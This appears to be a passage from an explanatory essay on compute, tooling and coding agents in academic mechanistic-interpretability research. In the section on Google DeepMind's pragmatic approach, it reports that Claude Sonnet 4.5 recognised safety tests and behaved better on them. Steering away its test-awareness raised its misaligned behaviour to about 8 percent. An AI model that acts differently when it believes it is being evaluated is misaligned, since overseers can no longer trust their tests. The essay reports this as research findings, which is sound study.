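Four 80 GB GPUs have 320 GB of memory, which is enough to load Llama 3.3 70B but not Llama 3.1 405B. So a typical academic could load a model almost eight times as large as the biggest one in the character-counting study.

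Even after a large model is loaded, experiments on it can be slow. In speed tests of NDIF, patching one batch of sentences on four H100s took 0.02 seconds for the smallest OPT model and 1.89 seconds for the one with 66 billion parameters. Patching every attention head in turn would take about three seconds on the small model, which has 144 heads, and almost two and a half hours on the large one, which has 4,608. A researcher who wants to try ten variations in a day will choose the small model, even with enough memory for both. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also lists the poor scaling of patching experiments among the field's obstacles.

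Better methods can reduce this cost. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a connection from component u to component v:

s(u→v) = (xᵤ − xᵤ′) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here xᵤ and xᵤ′ are u's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the last term measures how much a small change in v's input would change the result L. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every connection in the model. The estimate can be inaccurate because the effect may not grow in proportion to the change. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

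*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists two costs of feature dictionaries as barriers, particularly in academia: GPU time for training SAEs and fees for having commercial models label the features. Gemma Scope removed the training cost for Gemma, and Neuronpedia's labels removed much of the labeling cost.

Long waits for computing time may matter as much as the number of GPUs. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that researchers typically wait days to weeks, and that African researchers face six days between attempts, compared with 30 minutes for colleagues in rich countries. National programmes help some researchers. Allen and Taufer report that a US pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and that the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 towards a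 permanent version. But between 2014 and 2023, about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources were researchers at the top tier of US research universities.

Some researchers would choose small models even with unlimited hardware. To find out whether a mechanism appears every time a model is trained, they need several copies trained from different random starting points, or snapshots taken during training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that most models come with neither, and recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions. GPT-2 small is also useful because researchers already know a good deal about how it handles the Mary and John sentences and can check a new method against a known answer.

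Studying small models can become a habit. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) accepts that small models are valuable as controlled test cases but warns that the findings may not carry over to realistic settings. If they don't, the academic work is less valuable, whatever the reason for choosing a small model.

More computing power doesn't guarantee better research. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly linked to the number of GPUs, and more strongly linked to total computing speed. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Neither study is about interpretability, and well-funded groups may attract citations for reasons other than computing power.

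Many academics have adequate hardware and free software for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They probably stick to small models more because of how long each experiment takes than because they lack tools. Larger models pose a real barrier, because they have to run across several machines and few groups have either the machines or the code.

### Libraries that don't fit together

Researchers who build tools complain more about software that doesn't work together than about missing software. Seth and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to find a circuit, test it and then use it to change the model. Each method usually comes in its own repository with its own file format, so the researcher has to write code to connect them.

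This can distort results as well as waste time. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still behaves the same. They can replace the ablated activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two circuit-finding methods. Seth and colleagues say each repository has its own choice built in, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

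Their library, CircuitKIT, offers thirteen circuit-finding methods in one format. It also includes six kinds of test and seven ways to use a circuit, such as removing parts of a model that a task doesn't need. It can turn a spreadsheet of questions and answers into the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts that most methods require. Seth and colleagues think that having to write these pairs has kept circuit research on a few standard tasks. If so, that would be another reason so many papers return to the Mary and John example.

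CircuitKIT's own evidence has some of the same limits. Seven of its thirteen methods have been tested only on GPT-2 and the Mary and John task. In a comparison with rival libraries, TransformerLens scores zero in every category, but the categories are the ones CircuitKIT was designed to cover. CircuitKIT also doesn't support TransformerLens 3 yet, and it uses the company's own licence rather than a standard open-source one.

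In MURANO, Makou and colleagues connect recording, patching, steering, probes and SAEs as steps in a pipeline, and each step declares its inputs and outputs. In one comparison, an intervention took 10 statements in MURANO and 14 in nnsight. They say their case studies did not measure users' time or errors. Those measurements would be the most direct evidence on lost productivity, and no developer of these tools seems to have collected them.

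A shared framework doesn't guarantee matching results. Makou and colleagues repeated a study that found a direction in Llama 2 13B separating true statements from false ones. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88 percent of the gap between the model's "true" and "false" scores, compared with 85 percent in the original study. But in a related test of simple classifiers, one of the 24 accuracy figures differed from the original by more than 10 percentage points.

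MURANO runs on nnterp, which runs on nnsight, which runs on Hugging Face's code, so a change to Hugging Face's code can cause errors in MURANO, three levels up. Someone has to maintain each level, and academics may get little credit for doing so. Hao and colleagues classed just 1.5 percent of papers as about toolkits.

Fragmented tools are only one of the field's problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, argues that the methods need both conceptual and practical improvement before they can deliver many of the promised benefits. Even Anthropic, which has private tools, ample hardware and its own models, still calls engineering a bottleneck in its job advertisements.

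### Google DeepMind's case for simpler methods

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that much of the complex interpretability tooling had not been worth the effort. It announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team would instead pick concrete safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only when those failed.

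The main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another:

v = h(test) − h(real use)

h′ = h − αv

Researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the model's activations made it less aware of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which takes two short runs to make and needs only a hook.

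Google DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion. Its team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including Gemma Scope, and now says it would have made faster progress if it had measured usefulness instead of reconstruction error. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Simple classifiers and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

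If that is right, academics who couldn't afford to train SAEs in 2024 missed less than they feared, because they already had the simple methods. For example, a student can make a steering vector using only PyTorch.

The student may lack a model capable enough to be worth steering. The Sonnet experiment was possible only because the model had learned to recognise tests, and Google DeepMind says existing techniques struggle with the large models, long reasoning and complex tasks that now matter most. Simple methods require less special software, but they make researchers more dependent on capable models. As a partial substitute, outsiders can fine-tune an open model on invented documents until it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, and then study that behaviour. They can't be sure that the behaviour works the same way in a model that developed it without being trained to.

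Not everyone accepts the argument. A reader replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that judging research by its likely usefulness steers people away from discoveries like theirs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability requires the extra work of looking inside a model, yet has to compete with methods that don't. Research that improves understanding but doesn't outperform those methods may then disappear.

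Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate research orientations with different goals. Better tools matter more for the ambitious approach. Researchers can't map a whole model with a pair of prompts, so a lack of storage, GPUs and transcoders will hold them back much more than it would if they were trying to detect one known behaviour.

### What coding agents change

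Garçon was about 1,000 lines of code, which is a small job for a current coding agent, but the private systems underneath it would not be. The projects that Lin and colleagues listed in April 2026 support their remark that a tool can now take a few dollars and a prompt to build. One of them steers a model with a single command, and another, by a researcher from the physical sciences, looks for recurring patterns in attribution graphs.

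Zach Goldfine, who was still working through the ARENA course, built a harness for repeating published studies on other models. The user tells Claude Code or Codex which paper to replicate and which model to use, and the agent runs the experiment and submits the results. The harness runs on a MacBook for small models. Goldfine used it on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to produce a draft replication of Anthropic's study of emotion concepts. A few years earlier, a beginner would have had to learn several libraries first.

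Agents can also do work that once required a separate trained network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents write and test descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model whose weights would fit on one 80 GB GPU. Goodfire, where they work, published the results as a browsable neuron atlas. They report three tests:

- A model that read only the description could tell, with 95 percent accuracy, whether the neuron would activate on a passage or whether the passage was random text.
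- Activations predicted from the description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This applied to strong activations.
- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, and the second result provides little evidence about weak activations. Weak activations seem to matter less, though, since removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

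If neurons are good enough units of analysis, researchers don't need an SAE or its terabytes of stored activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata blames part of the earlier pessimism about neurons on weak tools and older models, and presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, poor tools misled researchers even at the best-equipped labs and helped push the field towards SAEs.

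Whether agents narrow the gap between labs and universities depends on how much time each spends on work other than programming. Suppose an academic project takes 100 hours of programming and 50 hours of waiting for GPUs, while a lab with better software and hardware needs 50 and 5. If agents do 90 percent of the programming, the academic total falls from 150 hours to 60 and the lab's from 55 to 10. The academic project saves twice as many hours, but the lab goes from finishing 2.7 times as fast to finishing six times as fast.

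Labs have some disadvantages in using AI agents. An agent's training data probably includes many public examples of TransformerLens code but none of a lab's private code, and security rules may limit what the agent can access. These disadvantages seem minor next to the labs' advantages, because an agent can't give academics GPUs or Claude's weights.

### Rerunning the results

Replications that take little effort are useful only if someone checks them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects: ten replications and ten open-ended studies by agents, and ten code repositories written by people. They built an AI evaluator that reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

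More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed a check on whether the claims, plan and evidence were consistent. These figures overstate the problem, because a single failure on a list was enough to fail a project, and a project had to pass in all three runs of the evaluator. Many of the failures were tooling problems, such as missing packages, models that wouldn't load, and arrays of the wrong shape when the code accessed attention heads. Such failures also occurred in the human repositories.

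Other failures affected the findings. In one replication, the agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, calculated from only some of the examples. A fresh run gave 0.72. Someone reading only the report would have had no reason to doubt the original score.

The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found, plus 51 that they missed. Its judgements matched theirs more than 80 percent of the time, but only about 45 percent on average when it couldn't run the code. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project, so few reviewers are likely to do these checks by hand. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one judged each project. The evaluator and the research agents used some of the same software, so they may miss the same problems.

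Goldfine's harness had no comparable record in April 2026. Neuronpedia planned to list its replications publicly and hoped to compare them with ones done by hand. For the emotion study, if a small open model gives a different result from Claude, even a careful check would not show whether the cause is a bug or a real difference between the models. Only Anthropic can run the same code on Claude to find out.
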